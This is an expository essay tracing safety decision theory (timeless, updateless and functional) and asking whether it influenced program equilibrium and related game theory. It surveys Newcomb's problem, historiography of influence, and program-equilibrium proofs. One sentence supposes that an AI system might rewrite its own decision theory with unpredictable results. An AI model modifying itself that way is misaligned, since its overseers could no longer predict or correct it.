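# Descent or Independent Invention? Decision Theory from AI Safety and Its Claimed Influence on Game Theory and Machine Learning

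## Two research traditions and the claim that one shaped the other

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Since about 2009, a fairly small group of AI safety researchers has worked on a version of it for artificial agents, which, unlike people, can run as identical copies and show one another their source code. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The rest comes mostly from LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009, and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. The term "safety decision theory" covers this work and later research that explicitly builds on it.

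Game theorists and machine learning researchers have meanwhile studied problems that look very similar, such as programs that read each other before they act, learners that influence other learners, and forecasts that change what they forecast. Both they and the safety researchers took their central examples from an older literature. Whether the academic work descends from the safety work, or at least owes it something, is hard to judge without knowing that literature.

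### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

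The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish each other for defecting, which changes the analysis considerably. The arguments relevant here concern the one-shot game, which the players play only once.

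Howard lists three reasons to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1, whereas a cooperator may get nothing. It also earns exactly one more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so game theorists call it dominant. And mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch and get 3 instead of 2. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken this as evidence against the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

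Howard traces an old argument for cooperating anyway to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966. If both players are completely rational and each knows this about the other, they will reach the same conclusion, because they face the same situation. That leaves only two possible outcomes, 2 each or 1 each, so a player who sees this should cooperate. Rapoport did not press the point and later preferred a different resolution.

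The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) did press it, in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his columns for *Scientific American*. He called people who reason this way "superrational". In 1983 he tested the idea on twenty friends. Each was to send him a single letter, C or D, to count as their move against all nineteen others, at $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and $5 for a lone defector. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter expected his friends to see the symmetry, but most defected. One, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over it but could not get around the fact that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter answered that a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. Later writers have refined both positions,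 but the disagreement is still recognizably the same.

Newcomb's problem raises the same issue with only one player. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 (Yudkowsky, 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. She has now left, and you must choose between taking the opaque box and taking both.

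The two standard schools of decision theory disagree:

- *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to pick the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, someone who takes one box can expect $990,000 on average, and someone who takes both can expect $11,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes one.
- *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to pick the act with the best effects. The million is in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so the causal decision theorist takes both, and usually finds the opaque box empty.

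The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem is the same problem as the Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin. One can see the resemblance by supposing that cooperating gives the other player a million dollars, while defecting gives the defector a thousand. Each player then receives the million only if a very similar mind cooperates, and can gain an extra thousand by defecting, whatever the other player does.

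Evidential decision theory gets the better payoff in Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion is the usual counterexample to it. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, and an arterial lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The sacrifice is pointless, since abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. Some refined versions of the theory recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently both take one box and smoke, and safety decision theory is largely an attempt to show that it can.

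### What safety decision theory added

There are three main versions, and they are close relatives.

Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* came first as an idea, though he was slow to publish it. An agent following it chooses as though it were determining the output of the abstract computation it runs, and therefore the output wherever else that computation runs. Yudkowsky takes the diagrams that causal theorists use to show what causes what and adds nodes for the results of computations, so that two systems running the same computation depend on a single node.

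Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in August 2009, when he gave up waiting for Yudkowsky's paper and posted an alternative on LessWrong. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent that knows its own source code and treats the world as a program that calls that code. The agent considers how the world-program would run for each output its code might return, without first discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

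Dai's example shows why that last feature matters. An agent has $100 and a coin is tossed. On heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay can expect to end up with $5,050 on average, assuming an accurate predictor, while one that would refuse ends up with $100. The updateless agent pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents refuse, even though they would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them in advance.

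*Functional decision theory* is the version written for academic philosophers. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, present it as a single rule: treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results. On their account, evidential, causal and functional decision theory all maximize expected utility and differ only in how the agent imagines the alternatives. An evidential agent conditions on its act, as if it had just learned of it. A causal agent imagines changing the act and its effects, and holds everything else fixed. A functional agent imagines changing the output of its decision function and everything that depends on that output, which may include another agent's move or a prediction made yesterday.

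| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Newcomb's problem** | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| **Smoking lesion** | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

All three safety theories rely on *logical dependence*, the link between two decisions that come from the same or a similar computation, without either causing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call it "subjunctive dependence", illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and displays 7336, you can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other. Their answers match because no working calculator could give a different one, whereas it would be a coincidence if both calculators were pink.

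The clearest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Howard's payoffs, against an exact copy that runs the same program on the same input. A causal agent treats the copy's move as already settled and assigns some probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth one more whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy defects by the same calculation, and each gets 1. A functional agent considers only two possibilities, because both moves come from the same function. If the function returns "cooperate", both get 2, and if it returns "defect", both get 1, so the agent cooperates.

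Yudkowsky and Soares admit that cooperating with a twin is nothing new, since an evidential agent does so too. They give a different reason for cooperating, which is that a copy computes the agent's decision. A good predictor does something close to that, but a lesion doesn't compute anything, so a functional agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

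If an agent's decision function in fact returns "cooperate", then the statement that it returns "defect" is false in the way a wrong sum is false, and it is not at all clear how the agent should reason about what would follow from it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account the main drawback of their theory compared with the causal one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how ordinary probability breaks down here. An agent certain that it will not do A gives A probability zero, so the probability of any result given A is zero divided by zero. The paper lists this among the field's open problems. Some philosophers reject the project before reaching this problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, maintains that taking both boxes is rational even though those who do so end up poorer.

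Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that decision theory is necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. Demski and Garrabrant add that an artificial agent is a small part of the world it acts on, so that world may well contain copies of it or accurate predictions of it. Stability is also a concern, because an AI system that can foresee its decision theory giving answers it would now reject has an incentive to rewrite itself, and nobody can be sure what the rewritten system would do.

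Very little of the underlying intuition was new in 2009, and the safety researchers acknowledged this. Yudkowsky describes timeless decision theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares name several philosophers who had explored similar ideas, including David Gauthier and Gary Drescher. Gauthier had considered players who can see one another's intentions, and recommended cooperating with anyone who would cooperate in return. The philosopher Peter Danielson later modeled such players as computer programs that other programs can read and execute. Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a test case. Drescher also took part in the LessWrong discussions, where he proposed his own variant a week after Dai's post, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision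 theory*.

### The influence claim

Four academic lines of work resemble this work closely enough to raise the question of influence. *Program equilibrium*, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named in 2004, concerns games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. *Opponent shaping* is a family of machine learning methods in which a learner accounts for how its own behavior will change what another learner learns. These methods can be used "to induce cooperation, but also to extort others", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. *Sequential social dilemmas* are games played over many steps, where cooperating or defecting is a course of behavior that an agent has to learn. *Performative prediction* concerns forecasts that change the outcome they predict once someone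 publishes or acts on them, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road.

The claim of influence can mean that academic work on agents that cooperate with and predict one another grew out of decision theory from AI safety or, more weakly, that the two bodies of work share problems and some vocabulary.

An outright statement of the strong form is hard to find in print. Some research agendas do set the lines side by side, and a newcomer might infer from them that one line descended from the other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), an agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists game theory, machine learning and decision theory together as fields it draws on. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes to develop a game theory for highly advanced AI agents because such agents differ in some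 ways from the players that game theorists usually study. Neither agenda makes a historical claim about descent, and the borrowing Clifton describes runs from the universities to the safety researchers, which is the opposite of what the strong form claims.

The weak form has better support, some of it from people who work on both sides. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) places research on program equilibrium within both the "cooperative AI tradition" and the "agent foundations tradition" (roughly MIRI's), and calls the two "sort of related to each other". His guest Oesterheld, a safety researcher who has published on program equilibrium, describes the writing on cooperation with copies as a "related but to some extent independent literature". He recalls that someone first proposed program games in about 1984 and that others reinvented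 them perhaps three times.

Filan also asked him whether the idea of cooperating with one's copies had inspired the first programs in that field, which cooperate only with programs identical to themselves. Oesterheld did not know, but the answer for at least one early paper is in print. Howard's 1988 article, published twenty-one years before LessWrong existed, begins with Rapoport's argument, cites Hofstadter's column, and then replaces the two rational players with two computer programs that can read each other.

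## What counts as descent and what counts as independent invention

Howard's article is an easy case because it predates LessWrong and so can't have borrowed from it. Much of the academic work that resembles safety decision theory came later, when borrowing was possible, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that anyone borrowed. Sociologists and historians have argued for about a century over how to tell a borrowed idea from one that two people had separately, and their answers suggest that proof is hard to get.

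### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, who later based his sociology of science partly on such cases, thought the historical record contained thousands. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) sets out the view that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. People kept rediscovering this view, which is itself evidence for it. Merton's partial list of those who stated it includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

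Merton had gone further in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that only discoveries that one person alone makes need special explanation. If so, it is unsurprising that similar ideas occur to two groups who have read the same literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma and both start thinking about artificial agents.

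Merton himself points out a gap in the argument. We know about the people who made a discovery, but usually not about those who worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers, of what ability, must work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it. Discoveries are inevitable only under conditions he calls "still poorly identified". Independent invention is common enough that one has to consider it in every case, but that doesn't justify assuming it.

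The best-known example of simultaneous discovery was also less independent than it first seemed. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve pioneers who had each grasped essential parts of the conservation of energy within a short period, and he looked for the conditions that had led them to it. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, expands the twelve to twenty and finds that virtually all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. The publications of one pioneer, Robert Mayer, were much better known at the time than historians had realized. Some of the resemblance also had a common cause. A confused critique of the idea of a "vital force" in living things, published by the chemist Justus von Liebig, prompted both Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz to think about how organisms produce heat and do work.

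Bowler and Morus (2020) question whether there was one thing for all these people to discover. The conservation of energy is a theoretical generalization, unlike a place or an object, and some of its supposed discoverers were not sure that energy existed in nature. Historians may have given one name to several ideas that were only partly the same.

### Evidence of influence

Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, proposed three conditions for claiming that one philosopher influenced another, which would rule out most such claims by historians of political thought. The two doctrines must be genuinely similar. The later writer must have been unable to find the doctrine in anyone except the earlier one. The similarity must also be very unlikely to be due to chance, which means ruling out that the later writer thought of the doctrine independently. Skinner argued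 that even Hobbes's supposed influence on Locke does not meet these conditions.

His second condition is particularly hard to meet for safety decision theory. Newcomb's problem, superrationality and programs that read each other's code were all in print before 2009, so a later author who used any of them could have found it in that earlier work.

Two ideas can also seem similar when they are not. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who contrasted a ruler's executive role with the people's legislative role. Modern scholars debated whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of an account of the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody put forward until about two centuries after Marsilius died. The doctrine also concerns political freedom, which was not his subject, and he had taken his remarks from Aristotle.

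Skinner had been even more pessimistic three years earlier. *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (Skinner, 1966) considers a historian who finds one matching doctrine after another and then shows that the later writer owned the earlier writer's books. A skeptic can still call the matches coincidence. A writer can also pick up an idea from a chance remark, or from misunderstanding one, which may leave no match to find. If the historian claims only that there are "echoes", he is saying little more than that one author reminds him of another. Skinner concluded that historians who trace influence are "betting and guessing".

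He has since called his early attacks ill-judged. Even if he was right, some guesses about influence are much safer than others, and the evidence about recent research is far better than that about Hobbes and Locke. Researchers now post dated drafts and publish full reference lists, and most are alive to answer questions.

Reference lists, the obvious place to start, can mislead both by what they include and by what they omit. Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis?* observes that people cite their professors, their co-authors and the big names in their field. They also miss relevant work that they have never come across. Some citations are courtesies, and others are added after the research is finished because a reviewer or a colleague has pointed out a similar paper.

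Missing citations are probably the bigger problem. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), Michael and Barbara MacRoberts examined fifteen papers on the history of genetics and found that the references covered only about 30 percent of the influences they could identify in the text. That is a small sample from one field, and the figure for machine learning may well be different, but the result is still a good reason not to read much into a single missing citation.

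Authors sometimes don't notice how much they have relied on someone else's work. Merton admitted in 1973 that "The Matthew Effect in Science", his article on how scientists get credit for their work, had drawn so heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been its co-author.

Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source and eventually forget who it was. Game theorists routinely use Nash equilibrium without citing Nash, although his name has survived. This can explain a missing citation only when a whole field has absorbed the idea, so it is a poor explanation for why a machine learning paper doesn't cite a forum post from a few years earlier that most people in the field had probably never read.

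Researchers' accounts of their own debts are useful, but they need checking too. Skinner notes that a writer may claim a famous source after meeting its ideas only secondhand, or may name one source to hide another. Denials are no more reliable. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, a fight over priority will probably appear a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to such matters, but about twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted boasts of having anticipated all of a rival's work "by about six years".

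Most acknowledgements are much vaguer than that. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is thanked in an early paper on opponent shaping, and the philosopher Toby Ord in one on sequential social dilemmas. This is evidence of contact, but not evidence that their ideas influenced the papers.

### A graded test

Six kinds of evidence can be put together into a test. None of them is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
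|---|---|---|
| **Date order** | That a work did not borrow from something later | That it borrowed from something earlier |
| **Access** | That borrowing was possible | That the author read the earlier work or used it |
| **Citation** | That the author knew of the earlier work by the time of publication | That the author needed it, or, if there is no citation, that the author did not know of it |
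| **Acknowledgement** | Contact, and sometimes what the contact contributed | That the work would otherwise have been different |
| **Distinctive shared feature** | A connection of some kind | Which work came first, or whether both used a third |
| **Counterfactual** | Descent, if there is good evidence that the work would have been different | Much in practice, since that evidence is rare |

Ideas should be dated from when they first circulated, which can be well before they were formally published. Yudkowsky had told people about timeless decision theory before he released a paper on it. An academic paper may have existed as a draft or a talk for a year or more before it appeared in a journal.

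Using a distinctive feature as evidence of descent is an idea from the study of manuscripts. If two copies of an old text agree where both are correct, that is little evidence that they are connected, because two careful scribes would agree anyway. If both leave out the same line or contain the same strange misspelling, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from a manuscript that already had the mistake. Merton notes that people have sometimes arrived at the same error independently, so even a shared error is not conclusive.

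A feature shared with a source is stronger evidence of borrowing when independent works rarely have it. Suppose that 90 percent of works that borrowed from the source would have the feature, and so would 60 percent of works that did not. Finding the feature then multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which is weak evidence. If only one in a thousand independent works would have it, finding it multiplies the odds by 900.

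A program that cooperates with exact copies of itself is weak evidence of descent, because it is one of the first things anyone would think of after asking how programs that can read each other might cooperate. Oesterheld recalls that people reinvented program games perhaps three times, which also suggests that such ideas are easy to reach independently. Use of an unusual term such as Yudkowsky and Soares's "subjunctive dependence", in their sense, would be much stronger evidence of descent.

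Descent requires that the later work itself would have been different without the earlier one, not that the field would never have had the idea. If Merton is right that someone else would eventually have made nearly every discovery, almost no work would count as descent under the stricter test.

Descent is *excluded* if the dates rule it out or the later author had no access to the idea, even through other people. It is *possible* if the dates and access allow it. It becomes *probable* if the author also credits the earlier work with the specific idea, or if the two works share a distinctive feature that the author is unlikely to have found elsewhere. Calling it *established* should also require drafts, letters or detailed testimony showing how the idea entered the work and what it changed.

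A claim of independent invention needs its own evidence, beyond a failure to find descent. The best evidence is that the later author had no access to the earlier work, or wrote the idea down before encountering that work. Good documentation that the author reached the idea by another route is nearly as good.

Any two works that look alike should then fall under at least one of five headings:

- *Descent*: the later work took an idea from the earlier one, directly or through intermediaries, and would have been different without it.
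- *Common ancestry*: the works resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier source. Howard's article and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, for example, both draw on Hofstadter.
- *Merger*: lines with separate origins are later combined in work that draws on both.
- *Independent invention*: two groups reached the same or a similar idea without either taking it from the other, and without a common source that already contained it.
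- *Shared vocabulary*: the works use the same words for different ideas, as Marsilius and the later theorists of separated powers did.

Classifying a pair of works starts with stating both ideas exactly, before looking at the history, because many resemblances disappear at that point. If the ideas are still similar and neither author borrowed from the other, the works have a common ancestor if both authors got the idea from the same source. Getting only the problem from the same source is not enough, because any two papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma would then count as related.

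A paper can also need more than one label, since its problem, method and main example may have different origins. Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which of two labels is correct, and the answer is then unknown.

### An undisputed case: Cavendish and Ohm

Ohm's law states that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage across it. Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Henry Cavendish had found much the same relation in 1781 by discharging electricity through tubes of salt water and then through his own body, and comparing how strong the shocks felt. He never published the result, and James Clerk Maxwell printed his electrical papers only in 1879, twenty-five years after Ohm's death. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Merton used Cavendish as an example in 1961 because others later repeated so many of his unknown discoveries.

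Cavendish found Ohm's law 46 years before Ohm did, so the dates allow descent. But his result stayed in private manuscripts throughout Ohm's life, and there is no sign that anyone passed it on, which rules descent out. The lack of a citation to Cavendish in Ohm's work is therefore not evidence either way.

The details of the two discoveries also differ. Ohm sent current through metal wires and measured it with a magnetic needle, and he modeled his theory on Joseph Fourier's account of how heat flows. That account appeared in 1822, after Cavendish had died, so Cavendish could not have reached the law the same way. Ohm's work would presumably have been the same if Cavendish had never done his experiments, so it counts as independent invention.

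Almost all the certainty in this case comes from the lack of access. That evidence doesn't exist for anything written after 2009, because LessWrong is a public website. No one can rule out that a particular machine learning researcher read it or talked to someone who had, so independent invention will usually be probable at best for recent work.

### A loose claim: MIRI and Google

In 2014 a critic with a physics PhD, writing on Tumblr as su3su2u1, described MIRI as mainly a producer of fan fiction and blog posts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, replied in the Slate Star Codex post *Tumblr on MIRI*, arguing in part that MIRI's influence had reached Google.

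His main example was Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. A MIRI grant had paid for some of Legg's early work, and Legg had once called MIRI "the best hope that we have". According to Alexander, Legg was pivotal in persuading Google to set up an AI ethics board. Two other people who were expected to hold Google to the board's recommendations, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were MIRI's largest and third-largest donors.

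The dates fit, and the evidence of access is better than in most claims of this kind. Legg even acknowledged help, though only financial help. The rest of the case is weak. Alexander's account doesn't link the board's design to any of MIRI's ideas, and a large company has plenty of other reasons to want an ethics board. The donations may not be evidence of MIRI's influence at all, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to donate to an organization that shares the worry.

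Alexander concedes that Legg, Tallinn and Thiel might have pushed for exactly the same board "if none of them had ever heard of MIRI at all". He falls back on a more general argument: very few people worried about AI in 2000, an organization set out to spread the worry, and the worry spread, so the organization was probably doing something right. That seems reasonable as a judgment of MIRI's publicity work over a decade, but it cannot show that MIRI caused any one event, so its influence on the ethics board is only a possibility. Even proof of that influence would not show whether safety decision theory had reached Google's researchers, because an ethics board is not a piece of decision theory.

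Alexander's better example was Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI, which gave three pages to the possibility that AI might end the human race and cited a paper by Yudkowsky on the subject. Russell's website also linked to MIRI, and he was due to attend one of its workshops. This example has a particular text, a citation and independent evidence of contact, but Russell and Norvig took up the argument about risk, and again not the decision theory.

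The critic wanted to measure influence by citations. He counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in MIRI's history. He also said that hardly anyone in academia cited them outside MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group with similar concerns.

The MacRobertses' result weakens this method but does not invalidate it. Suppose an author influenced by a work has only a 30 percent chance of citing it. One missing citation is then weak evidence against influence. But if ten authors were influenced and each decided independently whether to cite the work, the chance that none would cite it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. The true figure is probably higher because academics may share a reluctance to cite blog posts, which would make their omissions correlated. Even so, the absence of citations across a whole literature is much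 stronger evidence against influence than one missing citation.

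## Program equilibrium: from McAfee and Howard to Tennenholtz and Kalai

Of the four academic lines, program equilibrium looks the most like safety decision theory. In it, artificial agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because they have access to one another's source code. But its history is fairly easy to date, and most of it predates the opening of LessWrong in February 2009. At least two people, and probably three, seem to have invented the central program independently of one another and without help from AI safety.

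### The program game

Any game in which players 1 to *n* each have a finite set of actions can be turned into a *program game*. In the program game, each player *i* submits a program *p<sub>i</sub>* in an agreed language instead of choosing an action. Every program receives the texts of all the submitted programs as input and outputs either an action or a probability for each action. The players then receive the original game's payoffs for the resulting actions. Player *i*'s expected payoff is *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*).

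The programs are in *program equilibrium* if no player *i* has another program *p<sub>i</sub>*′ for which

*U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>i</sub>*′, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*) > *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>i</sub>*, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*).

This definition comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He points out that a program equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

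The definition works only if every program finishes. Two programs that each simulate the other before acting would run forever, because each would need the other's output first. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a language without loops, and he gives any player who submits a faulty program a payoff worse than any in the original game.

The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. (The name is recent. Howard called the program MIRROR.) With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the proof that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium takes only a few lines:

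1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. Suppose Player 2 submits some other program *q* instead. The texts no longer match, so Player 1's CliqueBot defects.
3. If *q* cooperates with probability *r*, Player 2 can expect 0 × *r* + 1 × (1 − *r*), or 1 − *r*. That is at most 1, which is less than 2.
4. The game is symmetric, so Player 1 cannot gain by switching either.

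Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since no player can get more than 1 against such a program. The program game therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing mutual defection as an equilibrium.

### How a program can recognize itself

Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for a program's own text, which lets CliqueBot compare its opponent with itself. In a language without such a term, CliqueBot can still be written by *quining*, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program stores a copy of half its text and uses that copy twice to reconstruct the whole. It therefore doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

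Howard first gives the method in plain English. His algorithm consists of some instructions, T, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that a candidate text begins with the quoted words and that the rest of it is those words again in quotation marks. The only text that passes is T followed by "T", which is the algorithm itself.

Howard also wrote a 37-line version in BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen store those instructions as data, and the last ends the program. The instructions go through the stored data twice, once to check each half of the candidate.

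Nakayama showed in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999) that the program also follows from a general theorem, the second recursion theorem. Every program can be encoded as a whole number, its Gödel number. The theorem states that for every computable function *f* of two numbers, some program with Gödel number *e* outputs *f*(*e*, *x*) when given *x*. Let *f*(*e*, *x*) be "cooperate" if *x* equals *e* and "defect" otherwise. Program *e* then cooperates only with copies of itself.

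### Computable and rational players

R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario seems to have had the idea first, in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". This is presumably the proposal that Oesterheld recalled. As the title indicates, McAfee was asking what an economic agent can compute. Howard credits him with the self-recognizing program and with applying it to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

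Game theorists usually assume that players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore asked what such a player would be like if it were a machine. He proposed studying players who know each other's Gödel numbers, or, as Howard puts it, have them written on their foreheads. The results were mostly negative. No machine can predict every opponent, because an opponent could work out what the machine predicts about it and then do the opposite.

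Luca Anderlini's "Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games" (1990) continued this line of work. Church's thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any explicit procedure. If rational play is an explicit procedure, some Turing machine should be able to play rationally in every game against every other machine, but Anderlini found that none can. He probably knew of the self-recognizing program, since an online catalog of mathematical papers lists his article among those related to Howard's.

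Howard, who worked at the London School of Economics, wanted to make sense of Rapoport's argument for cooperating. He took up Binmore's idea rather than enter "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". He replaced the assumption that the players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they know each other's programs.

He then imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other once. With five programs that always defect and five MIRRORs, each defector plays nine games of mutual defection and scores 9. Each MIRROR gets 1 against each of the five defectors and 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs, for a total of 13. A population of only MIRRORs would also resist small groups of invaders, which would score lower than the MIRRORs and die out. Howard regarded MIRROR as a solution to the one-shot game in the same sense that tit-for-tat,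 the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, is a solution to the repeated game.

Howard saw the main weakness of MIRROR. If someone adds a few spaces to one line of the program, the new version still recognizes exact copies of itself, but it and the original will defect against each other. He suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, which helps a little because the programs can then differ in everything else. The general problem, as he said, is to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming exploitable. FairBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, is one later attempt to solve it.

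Nakayama's earlier attempt used programs that cooperate with a whole family of similar programs, under any definition of similarity that a computer can check. But for every such program, there is another that cooperates with members of the family and gets exploited by them. He also proved that no program can always tell whether its opponent belongs to the full set of these family-recognizing programs. Nakayama acknowledged building on Howard's work, and noted that Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality describes the self-recognizing program in words and discusses several uses for it. Rubinstein was concerned with how economists should model people whose ability to reason is limited.

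### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, was thinking about the internet, where programs already acted for people, for example by bidding in eBay auctions. He expected more elaborate programs to follow. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Around the same time, he and Ronen Brafman proposed "learning equilibrium", in which the players choose learning algorithms.

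Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer with the key idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares two files and acts on the result, as MIRROR does.

His second theorem is much more general. It is modeled on the "folk theorems" for repeated games, which show that patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. A one-shot game has no later round for punishment, but a program can read the opponent's program and punish a deviation in the same round.

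The theorem requires a floor for each player, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if he or she responds as well as possible:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = min (over the others' strategies) max (over *i*'s actions) *u<sub>i</sub>*.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best response is to defect too, so each player's floor is 1. Tennenholtz proved that if the players can reach a combination of payoffs by randomizing independently, and each gets at least their floor, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs.

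Consider an unequal pair. Player 1 cooperates with probability 3/4 and Player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 can expect 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3, or 2.25. Player 2 can expect 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0, or 1.5. Both are above 1. Now let both players submit this program:

- If the other program is not identical to this one, defect.
- If it is identical and you are Player 1, cooperate with probability 3/4.
- If it is identical and you are Player 2, cooperate.

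A player who submits any other program faces certain defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though Player 2 has a poor deal and Player 1 gives up an extra point three times in four. In larger games, the program stores a separate punishment for each possible deviator.

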